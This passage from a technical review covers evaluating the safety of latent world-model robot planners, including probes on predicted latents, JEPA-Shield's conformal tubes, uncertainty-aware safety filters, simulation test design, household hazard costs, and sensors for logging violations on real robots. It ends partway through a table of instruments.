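Here ℓ(*z*) is negative if the latent *z* shows a failure and positive otherwise, and *z*′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action *a*. The minimum means that a single failure at any later time makes *V* negative. The maximum means that the robot chooses the actions that best avoid failure. For the car, *V* is negative. Reinforcement learning inside the world model finds both *V* and a fallback policy, the behaviour that avoids failure for as long as possible.

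| Addition | Labels it needs | How to check it in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier | Violation or no violation | Execute the candidate and log violations |
| Distance probe | Distance to the nearest hazard | Execute the candidate and log distances |
| Motion probe and hazard map | Robot positions, and the unsafe area in each image | Compare the path and the map with the true ones separately |
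| Safety value function | Violation or no violation | Execute the candidate, then the fallback policy |

The value function needs a different replay because it predicts what would happen if the fallback policy took over, and executing the candidate alone can't test that prediction.

### Accurate on real frames, wrong on predicted latents

A probe is easiest to train on the latents of real images, but during planning it is applied to latents from the predictor, which can differ. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn to predict one step ahead from a real frame's latent, but a planner feeds each prediction back in to get the next. After ten steps, the predictor's inputs may be unlike any in its training data. V-JEPA 2-AC's training includes some two-step predictions to reduce this problem.

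Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured how much a probe's error grows on predicted latents, using LeWorldModel in TwoRoom. The probe estimated the number of steps between the robot and its goal. This is not a safety quantity, but a distance probe would face the same difficulty. With the developers' released weights, the average error was 10.4 frames on latents of real images and 18.0 on predicted latents, an increase of 74 per cent. On a separately trained copy with a more accurate predictor, the error rose by only 3 per cent, so testing that copy alone would not have revealed the problem.

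Singh then trained the probe on both latents encoded from real images and latents produced by the predictor. With the released weights, the errors fell to 7.4 frames for real images and 8.2 for predicted latents, an 11 per cent gap. To make the predicted latents, the experimenter encodes the start of a recording, runs the predictor with the recorded actions, and labels each predicted latent with what actually happened at that step. For a safety probe, the labels would come from the simulator's log.

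Even after retraining, the probe guided planning less well than a simple linear probe that estimated the robot's position. With goals 100 steps away, planning succeeded in 35 of 50 trials with the linear probe, 17 with the retrained probe and 7 with the usual latent distance. Singh attributes this to linear probes becoming inaccurate more gradually than neural networks when the latents drift. Another possible reason is that the training latents came from recorded actions, while the planner tries many others. Either way, the probe's accuracy should be measured on the planner's own candidates. The study covers one small environment, with one training run per model.

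The linear probe also shows that a latent can hold information that the planning score captures poorly. The probe recovered the robot's position almost perfectly from the released model (*R*² = 0.96), but latent distance correlated only weakly with real distance (0.39).

A probe trained on predicted latents partly learns to correct its predictor's habitual errors, so it needs retraining whenever the developers change the predictor.

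### How JEPA-Shield checks a plan

JEPA-Shield is a parking planner that converts latents into positions before checking safety. An overhead camera films the car park. A car, or a tractor with a trailer, must park without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area, and the tractor must not jackknife. Kim and colleagues built the planner on a frozen LeWorldModel trained on about 12,000 to 13,000 recorded episodes in each setting, so its results are not evidence about encoders pretrained on video.

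The vehicle's actions come in blocks of 0.2 seconds. For each candidate, the world model predicts the latents, and a small network, the motion predictor, converts them into the vehicle's position and heading after each block. It receives three recent real latents, the predicted latents and the planned actions. It predicts eight blocks at a time, and the planner joins these pieces into a path of 4.8 or 6.4 seconds. Because the motion predictor takes predicted latents as input, it avoids the mismatch that Singh found.

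The unsafe-area decoder is a second network that reads the patch vectors of the current image and marks each pixel as safe or unsafe. It is trained on simulator images with the unsafe areas filled in, and the loss penalises a missed obstacle more than a false alarm. The planner makes this map once per planning cycle and uses it for every candidate, which assumes the obstacles stay still.

**Conformal tubes.** The predicted path will be slightly wrong, so the planner surrounds it with a tube of positions where the vehicle might really be. Conformal prediction sets the tube's width from errors on data that the networks did not train on. Kim and colleagues took 1,000 such recordings, predicted the path in each, and gave each recording one score:

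$$R = \max_{h,\,d} \frac{|\text{error}_{h,d}|}{\sigma_{h,d}}.$$

Here *h* is the time step, *d* is a coordinate such as sideways position or heading, and σ is the largest error in the training data for that step and coordinate. The score is the largest ratio of error to σ anywhere along the path. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the 951st smallest score sets the tube's width. If that score is 0.6 and σ for sideways position after two seconds is 0.5 metres, the tube extends 0.3 metres to each side at that time.

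The guarantee holds if a new plan comes from the same process as the 1,000 recordings. Its score is then equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 951st smallest recorded score is at least 951/1,001, just over 95 per cent. Whenever the score is that low, the real path stays inside the tube at every step.

The planner always keeps a backup plan, a stopping manoeuvre that has already passed the safety check. It takes a candidate's first block, adds a stop, and tests whether the whole tube avoids the unsafe area. If it does, the planner tests the first two blocks followed by a stop, and so on. At the first failure, it keeps the last version that passed. A candidate that heads for a wall thus becomes one that drives part of the way and stops.

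The planner does this to every candidate during the search and again to the final plan, which is an average of candidates and might be unsafe even if each candidate is safe. It then executes one block and replans. If the initial stopping manoeuvre fails the check, the planner reports failure instead of returning a plan.

### JEPA-Shield's results and ablations

The table gives success rates in per cent, from 96 episodes per setting. The third setting is a photorealistic version of a real car park.

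| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, distance to goal image | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| DINO-WM, distance to goal image | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| LeWorldModel with a clearance probe | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| JEPA-Shield without the tubes | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

The full system had no violations. The version with a clearance probe, which predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle and adds a large penalty when that distance is negative, had violations in 36.5, 41.7 and 12.5 per cent of episodes. The probe might have overestimated the clearance, or the planner might have selected a candidate despite its penalty. Replaying the candidates would distinguish between these causes.

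Removing the shield led to violations in 34.4 per cent of the tractor's episodes, so the shield clearly matters. The evidence for the tubes is weaker. Without them, some violations returned in the first two settings. The tractor's success rate also fell from 82.3 to 72.9 per cent, but that is a difference of nine episodes and could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much the world model contributes. The motion predictor receives the planned speed and steering, and the simulator carries out those commands instantly, so the commands alone might determine most of the motion. None of the ablations tests this by removing the predicted latents.

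### Why the guarantee may not cover the chosen plan

The 95 per cent guarantee applies to a plan generated in the same way as the calibration data, which were actions recorded from an expert or a controller. The planner, however, chooses its plan by searching over many candidates, 3,840 per decision for the tractor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidates at once, and that applying it to the chosen plan requires an extra assumption.

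The search can favour candidates whose tubes are wrong, just as it favours underestimated costs. Suppose five of 1,000 candidates drive through an obstacle that their tubes miss, and every other tube is correct. The tubes cover 99.5 per cent of the candidates, but if the obstacle lies across the shortest route, the planner chooses one of the five.

The guarantee also has a narrow scope:

- It covers errors in the predicted motion but not in the map. If the decoder misses a parked car, the tube can be perfect and the vehicle will still hit it.
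- It applies only at the ends of the 0.2-second blocks. At the top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle travels 30 centimetres between those moments.
- It concerns one plan carried out to the end. One successful parking manoeuvre took 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and a 5 per cent chance of error in each says little about the whole episode.

An experimenter could calibrate the tube on plans the planner actually chooses by running the planner from many saved states, executing each chosen plan to the end, and recording its worst error. But changing the tube width changes which plans the planner chooses, so the calibration data no longer match. The experimenter could avoid this problem by fixing the new width and then counting false-safe plans from fresh starting states. The 288 clean episodes don't show whether the calibration holds, because they were scored for violations, not for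 how often the vehicle left its tube.

### Filters and hallucinated safe states

A latent safety filter checks the next action instead of a whole plan. A planner, a trained policy or a human operator proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next latent. If the safety value *V* of that latent is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

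Both *V* and the fallback policy learn from futures that the world model predicts, and those predictions can be dangerously wrong. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model whose training data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A value function that learns from this prediction will treat the forbidden area as safe.

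The predicted latent looks like an ordinary safe scene, so inspecting it does not reveal the error. Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, therefore examines the step that produced it. Several networks predict the next latent from the current one and the action, and each also estimates how random the outcome is. If their predictions differ by more than this randomness explains, the model probably has too little data about the step. UNISafe counts such steps as failures when it trains *V*, so the fallback policy learns to avoid them.

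In one test, the car's training data contained no failures. A detector that judged only the predicted latent had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for UNISafe. A harder test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions, in per cent.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
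|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety value only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, with randomness counted as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Distinguishing ignorance from randomness matters because treating both as danger, as in the last row, prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, using recordings similar to its training data. This guarantees that it will rarely flag a familiar step by mistake. The guarantee doesn't extend to catching unfamiliar steps, and one attempt in five still failed.

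### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

If a safe scene and an unsafe one have the same latent, a filter has to reject both or accept both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much caution this requires.

They divided recorded steps into cells, each containing similar latents and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous step. Here is an invented example:

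| Cell | Safe steps | Hazardous steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |

Cells 2 and 3 are mixed and contain 50 of the 100 safe steps, so the overlap is 50 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject both cells to avoid all ten hazardous steps, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe steps it can reject. A real filter can reject fewer safe steps by distinguishing between steps within a cell, unless their latents are identical.

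The experiment used a ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. A step was hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs:

- a classifier on the latent of an unchanged world model
- a classifier on the latent of a world model trained to predict the safety labels too
- a classifier on the latent of a separate encoder, trained only on the safety labels

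Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. Each scene pair in the table consists of two images that differ only in the block's position, and the same action is safe in one and hazardous in the other.

| Result, in per cent | Unchanged world model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
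| Safe actions rejected | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| All hazardous actions accepted | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Scene pairs distinguished | 0 | 10 | 86 |
| Goals reached with the filter | 39 | 32 | 72 |

Moving the block made almost no difference to the unchanged world model's latent, although the block was plainly visible in the images. The filter on that latent still met its 2 per cent target because most hazards involved walls, and it could infer those from the ball's position and speed. But it accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. An overall error rate can therefore look acceptable even when the latent holds almost no information about one source of hazard, so an audit should report false-safe rates for each kind of hazard separately.

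The separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, while cutting block contacts from 11 to 1 per cent of episodes and wall contacts from 37 to 6 per cent. Its rejection rate for safe actions was low, at 16.1 per cent, whereas a classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and block rejected 25.9 per cent. The rejection rate evidently depends on how well the classifier learns to use its information as well as on how much it receives.

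Adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped here, which is a reason for caution about designs with a cost head, although the result comes from one training run in one maze. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports the opposite in a task with two balls. LeWorldModel's latent encoded one ball but not the one that the robot controlled. Adding an output for physical quantities made the latent encode both balls and improved planning.

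Neither study tested an encoder pretrained on images or video. Such an encoder might retain information about the block, since it did not learn from the maze recordings, or it might miss a small hazard that rarely matters in ordinary footage. Comparing the two latents of each scene pair is a simple way to check, because if they are nearly the same, no probe can recover the difference.

### Filters that respond to prediction errors

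UNISafe detects model errors by checking whether its networks disagree, so it can miss errors that all the networks share. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks continued to agree, and UNISafe intervened too late to prevent a collision.

After each action, the filter that Cao and Bansal propose measures the world model's error by comparing the latent it predicted with the latent of the new image. Recent errors determine a radius, which grows as the predictions get worse. The filter looks for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted latent, and if that value is below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the car turned away in time.

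Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius, with a chosen target of errors exceeding it on 20 per cent of steps. A running level α starts at 0.20. It falls by 0.04 whenever an error exceeds the radius, which makes the next radius larger, and rises by 0.01 otherwise, which lets the radius shrink. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius. A cap based on earlier recordings keeps the filter from including latents too far from the prediction.

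Cao and Bansal tested this on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded attempts, half of which had originally failed, under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk, and with delayed camera images. They ran each of four filters 120 times. With delayed images, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failed attempts as the best of the other three. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had fewer failures than the adaptive filter, but UNISafe often stalled without finishing.

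The accompanying theorem is weak at the settings used on the real arm. For a run of 100 steps, it guarantees with 75 per cent probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 62 per cent of steps. It doesn't limit the number of violations. The filter also becomes more conservative only after an error has appeared, which may be too late if the first large error is the collision.

The filter also can't detect a hazard that the encoder has dropped. If the block is missing from both the predicted latent and the latent of the real image, the two agree and the error stays small. A scene-pair test is therefore still necessary, however well the filter adapts. For a paired-candidate test, the log must include the filter's recent errors and its current α, because the filter can accept a candidate at one moment and reject the same candidate at the next.

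### Collision predictions from V-JEPA features

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* comes close to testing V-JEPA 2-AC against logged violations. It uses LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks in which the simulator records every contact. A collision classifier on features from a V-JEPA-style video encoder had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen collision a higher risk than a randomly chosen safe example 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Features from DINOv2 scored 0.79, and the full system, which also predicts the effects of actions and is trained for calibration, scored 0.88.

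The calibration training affected the predicted probabilities more than the ranking. Without it, the AUROC was 0.87, but the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates was 14 percentage points instead of 4. That difference would affect which plans a planner with a fixed risk limit accepts.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* reports rates of missed collisions that are hard to accept. It compares the methods at a threshold meant to catch 90 per cent of collisions, so each should miss about 10 per cent, but the reported rates range from 14 per cent for the full system to 88 per cent for random guessing. Choosing the threshold on separate data could explain a small discrepancy, but not a gap this large.

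The classifier used a reimplementation of the V-JEPA approach, not the released V-JEPA 2-AC model. The planned experiment to rank alternative actions and compare their real outcomes did not take place, so the results don't show how often a planner would select a false-safe candidate. The closest evidence for a model with a pretrained encoder is about DINO-WM. In 30 replayed sweeps on the real arm, Agrawal and colleagues' filter kept the sweets out of the forbidden zone in more than 98 per cent of recorded states. That figure measures the robot's behaviour, which depends on the fallback policy as well as the predictions.

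A paired-candidate test of V-JEPA 2-AC itself would need a simulated arm, a collision probe trained on the model's predicted latents, and a longer planning horizon than its developers used. In their object-handling trials, the planner scored 8,000 candidates per decision but planned only one action ahead, which moved the arm at most about 13 centimetres. A collision prediction over that distance could warn of a glass beside the gripper but not of one further along its path.

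## Building scenes that test video-trained models fairly

V-JEPA 2-AC learned from recordings of real robot arms. Suppose an experimenter tests it in a simulator with flat colours and no shadows, and it predicts that a path through a wine glass is safe. The model may be bad at predicting collisions, or its encoder may not register the simulated glass. A fair test has to distinguish these cases. It also needs suitable camera positions, a clock that runs while the planner computes, and hazards that resemble those in a home.

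### Making simulated images look real

A photorealistic renderer calculates how light travels between modelled surfaces. Everything in the scene can move, but someone has to model each object and its materials. Gaussian splatting instead fits many soft, coloured ellipsoids to photographs or a video of a real place until the rendered views match the images. It can then draw the place from nearby viewpoints. The ellipsoids have no mass or friction, so the experimenter must add collision shapes and a physics model. The original lighting is usually fixed in the colours, so an object added later may lack a convincing shadow.

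VParkBench, the benchmark on which JEPA-Shield parked without a violation, has plain and splatted scenes. Kim and colleagues drew the plain ones from simple shapes, with 16 spaces for cars and 40 bays for tractors with trailers. They made the splatted one by reconstructing a real 12-space car park from video, inserting vehicle models and linking their positions to the simulated motion. An experimenter can therefore rearrange the parked cars without filming again.

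In each setting, half of the 96 scenarios require forward parking and half require reverse parking, with a neighbouring vehicle on one or both sides. To succeed, the vehicle must stop within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. The tractor must also avoid jackknifing.

Most planners did better in the splatted car park than in the plain one. Kim and colleagues point out that the splatted car park is also smaller and requires different manoeuvres, so the difference doesn't show that realistic images help. LeWorldModel had also trained on recordings from each setting, so neither tested it on unfamiliar images.

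A scene can also be too hard to reveal much about safety, because a planner that gets lost on the way to the goal may never reach the hazard the experimenter wanted to test. LeWorldModel's image-goal planner succeeded in at least 97 per cent of trials when the goal was about a metre away, in about a third at 2.4 metres, and in at most 21 per cent at 4 metres. The full parking tasks start 6.8 to 11.8 metres from the goal.

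Most video generators are unsuitable as the simulator, even though their images look real. The test compares predicted constraint violations with actual ones, and measuring the actual ones usually requires access to objects' states or physical parameters. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting such models offered a way to query these during a run.

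### Separating appearance from dynamics

The experimenter can render the same simulated scene twice, once plainly and once realistically, and have the world model score the same candidates from both sets of images. The physics is identical, so each candidate has one true cost *c* and two predicted costs:

$$c - \hat c_{\text{plain}} = \underbrace{(c - \hat c_{\text{real}})}_{\text{error that remains}} + \underbrace{(\hat c_{\text{real}} - \hat c_{\text{plain}})}_{\text{effect of appearance}}.$$

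If a candidate has a true cost of 1 and predicted costs of 0.2 from plain images and 0.9 from realistic ones, appearance accounts for 0.7 of the 0.8 gap. Encoding images of the actual outcome, as in the earlier replay tests, then shows how much of the remaining 0.1 comes from the predictor and how much from the cost probe.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied appearance in this way for robot policies, changing lighting, surfaces, viewpoint and occlusion but not the physics. Visual changes harmed safety far more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did. A diagnostic test should change one thing at a time, but each difficulty level here kept the changes from the level before, so a drop at one level can't be attributed to a single change.

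To test dynamics, the experimenter keeps the rendering fixed and varies friction, mass or the response of the arm's motors. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes varying both appearance and physics in reconstructed tasks. Changing the appearance requires only new predictions, but changing the physics alters the true costs, so the experimenter has to run every candidate again.

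The experimenter can also check a splatted scene against real photographs of it. They can leave out a tenth of the photographs when building the scene, render it from the camera positions of those omitted, and run the encoder and probe on each omitted photograph and its matching rendering. If the probe's estimate of the distance to a hazard differs by 4 cm between the two, the test can't resolve errors much smaller than that.

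Realistic images don't help if the model's latent omits the objects. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) built a pushing task with several small objects. LeWorldModel, which solves 98 per cent of ordinary Push-T trials, succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on this task, and probes could not recover the positions of the pusher or the objects from its latent. Doubling the size of the objects did not help, but making more of the picture respond to the robot's actions raised success from 0.5 to 53 per cent. A model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder reached only 4.8 per cent on the original task, so pretraining on images did not solve the problem.

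A scripted controller with access to the simulator's state solved three of the four difficulty levels completely, which shows those levels can be solved. Kitchen scenes need the same two checks before any safety test: a probe for the position of each important object, and a scripted controller that can finish the task safely.

### Camera position

V-JEPA 2-AC receives actions as movements along the robot's own axes, but its only visual input is one uncalibrated camera image. It has to infer from the image which way those axes point, often without the robot's base in view. The developers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

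*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a later measurement of the problem. The camera stood at angles between about 35 and 85 degrees around the table, where 0 is at the robot's base and 90 is to its left. At each angle the arm made 200 random horizontal movements, and the model inferred each movement from the images before and after it. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation, which changed almost linearly with the camera's angle.

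Replanning can correct the robot's course after such an error, but it can't undo a collision. If the inferred axes are 20 degrees off, a 13 cm movement ends about 4.5 cm from the predicted position. That is enough to hit a glass that the plan clears by 3 cm.

The test should therefore repeat the predictions from a range of camera angles and report a false-safe rate for each. Moving the camera doesn't change the true costs, so a fixed set of candidates needs to be replayed only once for all angles. The developers suggest correcting the error by rotating the model's actions after a short calibration, but didn't do this in their experiments. The simulated robot should use that correction if the real robot will.

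*Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that avoids the inference by converting each action into the camera's coordinates, which requires knowing where the camera is. The paper also compares the predicted distance to the goal with the distance observed after the action, separately for each camera. A safety test could likewise compare predicted and true cost for each camera.

### Planning time

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics card. A pick-and-place trial allowed up to 18 actions, so choosing them could take nearly five minutes. The Cosmos video generator took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidate actions to evaluate.

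A simulator normally pauses while the planner computes. This is harmless if nothing else moves, as in VParkBench, where the other vehicles are parked. But if the arm takes 16 seconds to plan, a person walking at 1 metre per second covers 16 metres in that time. The arm stands still while it plans, but then carries out an action chosen from a 16-second-old image.

If hazards move, the simulator should therefore advance by the planning time δ before the robot acts. Running each candidate both from the state the planner saw, at time *t*, and from the later state separates the effect of the delay from the model's error:

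$$c_{t+\delta} - \hat c = \underbrace{(c_{t+\delta} - c_t)}_{\text{effect of delay}} + \underbrace{(c_t - \hat c)}_{\text{model error}}.$$

The experimenter should measure δ on the computer the robot will use and then hold that value constant. Otherwise the violation rate would depend on how busy the test machine was.

### True costs for household hazards

The next table gives a possible true cost for each hazard.

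| Hazard | Quantity to log | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Spill | Liquid outside the container, or the container's tilt | Tilt is accurate, but the angle at which liquid spills varies |
| Dropped object | Distance fallen without support | Good for the fall, poor for whether the object breaks |
| Crushed object | Squeezing force | Reasonable for a steady grip on a rigid object, poor for soft ones |
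| Excessive force | Peak contact force | Good for whether contact occurred, poor for the peak of a brief impact |
| Person | Distance to the robot, and the robot's speed | Accurate distances, but scripted behaviour |
| Hidden obstacle | Contact, and the share of the obstacle in view | Good for visibility; contact as for other objects |

**Spills.** *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a tilt of more than 15 degrees during transport as a sign of a spill, because its kitchen scenes don't simulate spills. In a mug 7.5 cm wide, water filled to 1 cm below the rim reaches the edge at a tilt of about 15 degrees, but water filled to 3 cm below the rim reaches it at 39 degrees. Steadily accelerating an upright mug sideways at 2.6 metres per second squared also tilts the water's surface by 15 degrees, which a rule based only on the mug's tilt misses.

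**Drops and crushing.** Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object a health score that starts at 100. At each step, they split the contact forces into a part along the object's acceleration, *F*∥, which is large in an impact, and a part across it, *F*⊥, which is large in a squeeze. The mechanical damage is

$$d = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0),$$

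where *E* is the load that the object can bear and the other constants set its sensitivity. With α = β = 1, *E* = 30 newtons and Λ = 2, an egg under a total squeeze of 40 newtons loses 20 points per step and is destroyed in five. The formula contains no time step, so halving the step would destroy the egg in half the time unless the experimenter also halved Λ. Users set the constants by hand, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the result only approximates real damage.

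They also calculate damage from heat and from liquid touching an object such as a laptop, but only in OmniGibson, a simulator that tracks temperatures and fluids. Their RoboCasa version covers only mechanical damage.

**Force.** Fan and colleagues set a limit of 200 newtons, based on a standard for robots that work beside people. That limit is a poor guide to what a wine glass can withstand, and they offer a stricter one of 50 newtons for fragile objects. They warn that MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts, so recorded peak forces depend partly on the simulator. In runs that exceeded a force limit, the longest excess typically lasted one control step in tabletop tasks and four in kitchens, so a log that samples less often could miss it.

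Fan and colleagues' scenes have no people, and the "collaborative" category in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark measures the distance between a robot's two arms. An experimenter has to add a moving body and choose a minimum safe distance. If a person's hand moves at 1 metre per second, and the robot's arm moves at 0.25 metres per second and needs 0.4 seconds to stop, the gap between them can shrink by up to 0.5 metres before the arm stops. The simulator calculates that gap accurately, but a scripted hand won't flinch or reach for a falling mug as a real one might.

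**Hidden obstacles.** The simulator knows where a hidden glass is, so the true cost is easy to log. The experimenter can measure how much of the glass the camera could see by rendering it with and without the objects in front of it and comparing the visible pixel counts. The experimenter should report results for glasses the robot saw earlier separately from those for glasses it never saw. Overlooking a glass it saw earlier is a failure of memory. A planner can allow for glasses it never saw only by slowing down near blind corners.

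### What recent manipulation benchmarks record

Several benchmarks from 2026 log violations like these. Some hazards depend on the order of events. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes rules for them, such as not touching a clean bowl after raw food until the gripper has been sanitised. *MANIGUARD* (2026) includes a task in which the robot must close a jar before lifting it. A planner can't tell from the current image alone whether touching the bowl would break the rule, so its memory has to cover the earlier contact with raw food, and the saved simulator state has to record that contact.

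Other violations appear only after the task is over. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore holds the robot still for five seconds after it succeeds and checks whether anything slides, tips or falls.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| SafeStage, by Luo and colleagues | 97 tasks in Isaac Sim | Contact, clearance, drops, support, stability after completion |
| SafeVLA-Bench, by Fan and colleagues | Existing LIBERO and RoboCasa tasks | Force, displaced objects, tilt, slipping, joint torque, self-collision |
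| OopsieVerse, by Balaji and colleagues | 32 household tasks in two simulators | Health of each object and the robot |
| ForesightSafety-VLA, by Lyu and colleagues | 66 scenarios in RoboTwin | Margins for force, heat, clearance, arm spacing and order of actions |
| SafeManip, by Huang and colleagues | 50 RoboCasa and 40 LIBERO tasks | Broken rules per triggering event, such as per grasp, and their duration |
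| *MANIGUARD* | Manipulation tasks with formal rules | Drops, tilting, steps out of order |

The logs seem fairly dependable. Luo and colleagues compared their automatic verdicts with human judgements of 240 videos. People agreed with 96 per cent of the violations the software reported, and the software found 99 per cent of those people reported. Both the people and the software could have missed a very brief contact.

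These benchmarks score what a robot did, so a paired-candidate test must also include the planner's predictions. Two of the four policies that Luo and colleagues tested include world models, but the results don't show whether those models predicted the violations. Across all four policies, 34 per cent of runs completed the task, and only 10 per cent did so safely.

Some tasks may be impossible to complete without breaking a rule. When Fan and colleagues tested nine policies on moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run broke a rule. The policies may all have missed a safe solution, or the task may require a forbidden contact. Luo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping only tasks with at least one safe solution.

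### A worked specification for one kitchen task

The robot must carry an open mug of water 60 cm along a counter and put it on a coaster. The limits below are starting points, and the experimenter should choose final values before the test.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Scene | A MuJoCo kitchen with a Franka arm and a 7.5 cm wide mug, treated as full to 1 cm below the rim |
| Hazards | A wine glass near the direct path; a second behind a cereal box in half of the layouts; a hand that reaches in at 1 m/s in a quarter of them |
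| Observations | One 256 × 256 colour image before each decision, from 35, 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85 degrees in separate runs |
| Appearance | Plain and photorealistic versions of every image |
| Actions | Plans of eight actions, each moving the gripper at most 13 cm, at up to 0.25 m/s |
| Clock | Paused in one run, and advancing by the measured planning time in another |
| Success | The mug stands upright on the coaster five seconds after release |

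If computing time grows in proportion to plan length, V-JEPA 2-AC would take about two minutes to plan eight actions on its developers' hardware.

**Constraints.** Each rule has a margin that is negative during a violation:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_{\text{spill}} &= 15^\circ - \arccos\frac{b \cdot (a - g)}{\lVert a - g \rVert} \\
m_{\text{drop}} &= 0.02 - (z_0 - z) \\
m_{\text{force}} &= 50 - \max_k \lVert f_k \rVert \\
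m_{\text{crush}} &= 40 - \max(f_{\text{left}}, f_{\text{right}}) \\
m_{\text{glass}} &= 0.005 - \max_i \lVert x_i - x_i(0) \rVert \\
m_{\text{person}} &= 0.01 - v
\end{aligned}$$

Lengths are in metres, forces in newtons and speeds in metres per second.

- **Spill:** *b* is the direction of the mug's axis, *a* its acceleration and *g* gravity, so the rule covers both tilting and jerking. It applies while the gripper holds the mug off the counter.
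- **Drop:** *z* is the mug's height and *z*₀ its height when it lost support. The rule applies until something supports it again.
- **Force:** *f*ₖ is the force at contact *k*, for every contact that involves the arm or the mug except the fingers' grip.
- **Crush:** the two forces are those of the fingers on the mug.
- **Glass:** *xᵢ* is the position of wine glass *i*, which may move by at most 5 mm.
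- **Person:** *v* is the speed of the fastest part of the arm. The rule applies once the hand has been within 0.5 metres for 0.4 seconds, which gives the arm time to stop.

The true cost of an action under each rule is 1 if the margin is negative at any physics step during the action, and 0 otherwise.

**Resets.** The experimenter lets each new layout settle for a second, then discards it if any margin is negative or the scripted controller can't finish safely. A saved state contains the physics state, the arm controller's memory, the hand's place in its script, how long ago the hand came near, the glasses' original positions and all random seeds. After a plan's eighth action, the arm holds still for five seconds. The experimenter records violations during that period in a separate column because the planner's prediction did not cover them.

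At every physics step, the simulator records all positions, speeds, contact forces and margins. At every decision, it records the image, the camera angle, the renderer, the planning time, and how much of each glass and of the hand is visible. The planner's log of candidate plans and their predicted costs is kept with these records. Six camera angles and two renderers give twelve sets of predictions for the same candidate plans. The planner may choose a different plan under each set, so each chosen plan needs its own replay.

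The model needs a separate probe for each rule, and the results should be kept separate too. A camera can show that a mug is tilted but not how hard two fingers press on a rigid one. A false-safe prediction under the crush rule may therefore mean that the robot needs a force sensor rather than a better world model.

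## Estimating violations on real robots

A real robot has no log of its true constraint violations, so the experimenter has to build one from instrument readings. The robot also can't return to an earlier state, so the experimenter needs a substitute for replaying candidate plans. Each trial takes minutes of somebody's time, and with only a few dozen real trials, the experimenter also needs to know how much thousands of simulated ones can add to the estimates.

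### Instruments that replace the log

The instruments that record violations should be independent of the planner. If one camera supplies both the planner's observations and the record of violations, a glass the camera can't see is missing from both, and a false-safe prediction looks correct.

| Instrument | What it records | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Force-torque sensor at the wrist | Forces on the gripper and whatever it holds | Contacts with the forearm or elbow |
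| Torque sensors in the joints | Contacts anywhere along the arm | Light touches, which joint friction hides, and pushes that turn no joint |
| Motion capture | Positions of markers, often to within a millimetre | Hidden markers, liquids, and whether two close objects touched |
| Contact skin | Where something touched the robot, and how hard | Gaps in the skin, and objects that the robot is holding |
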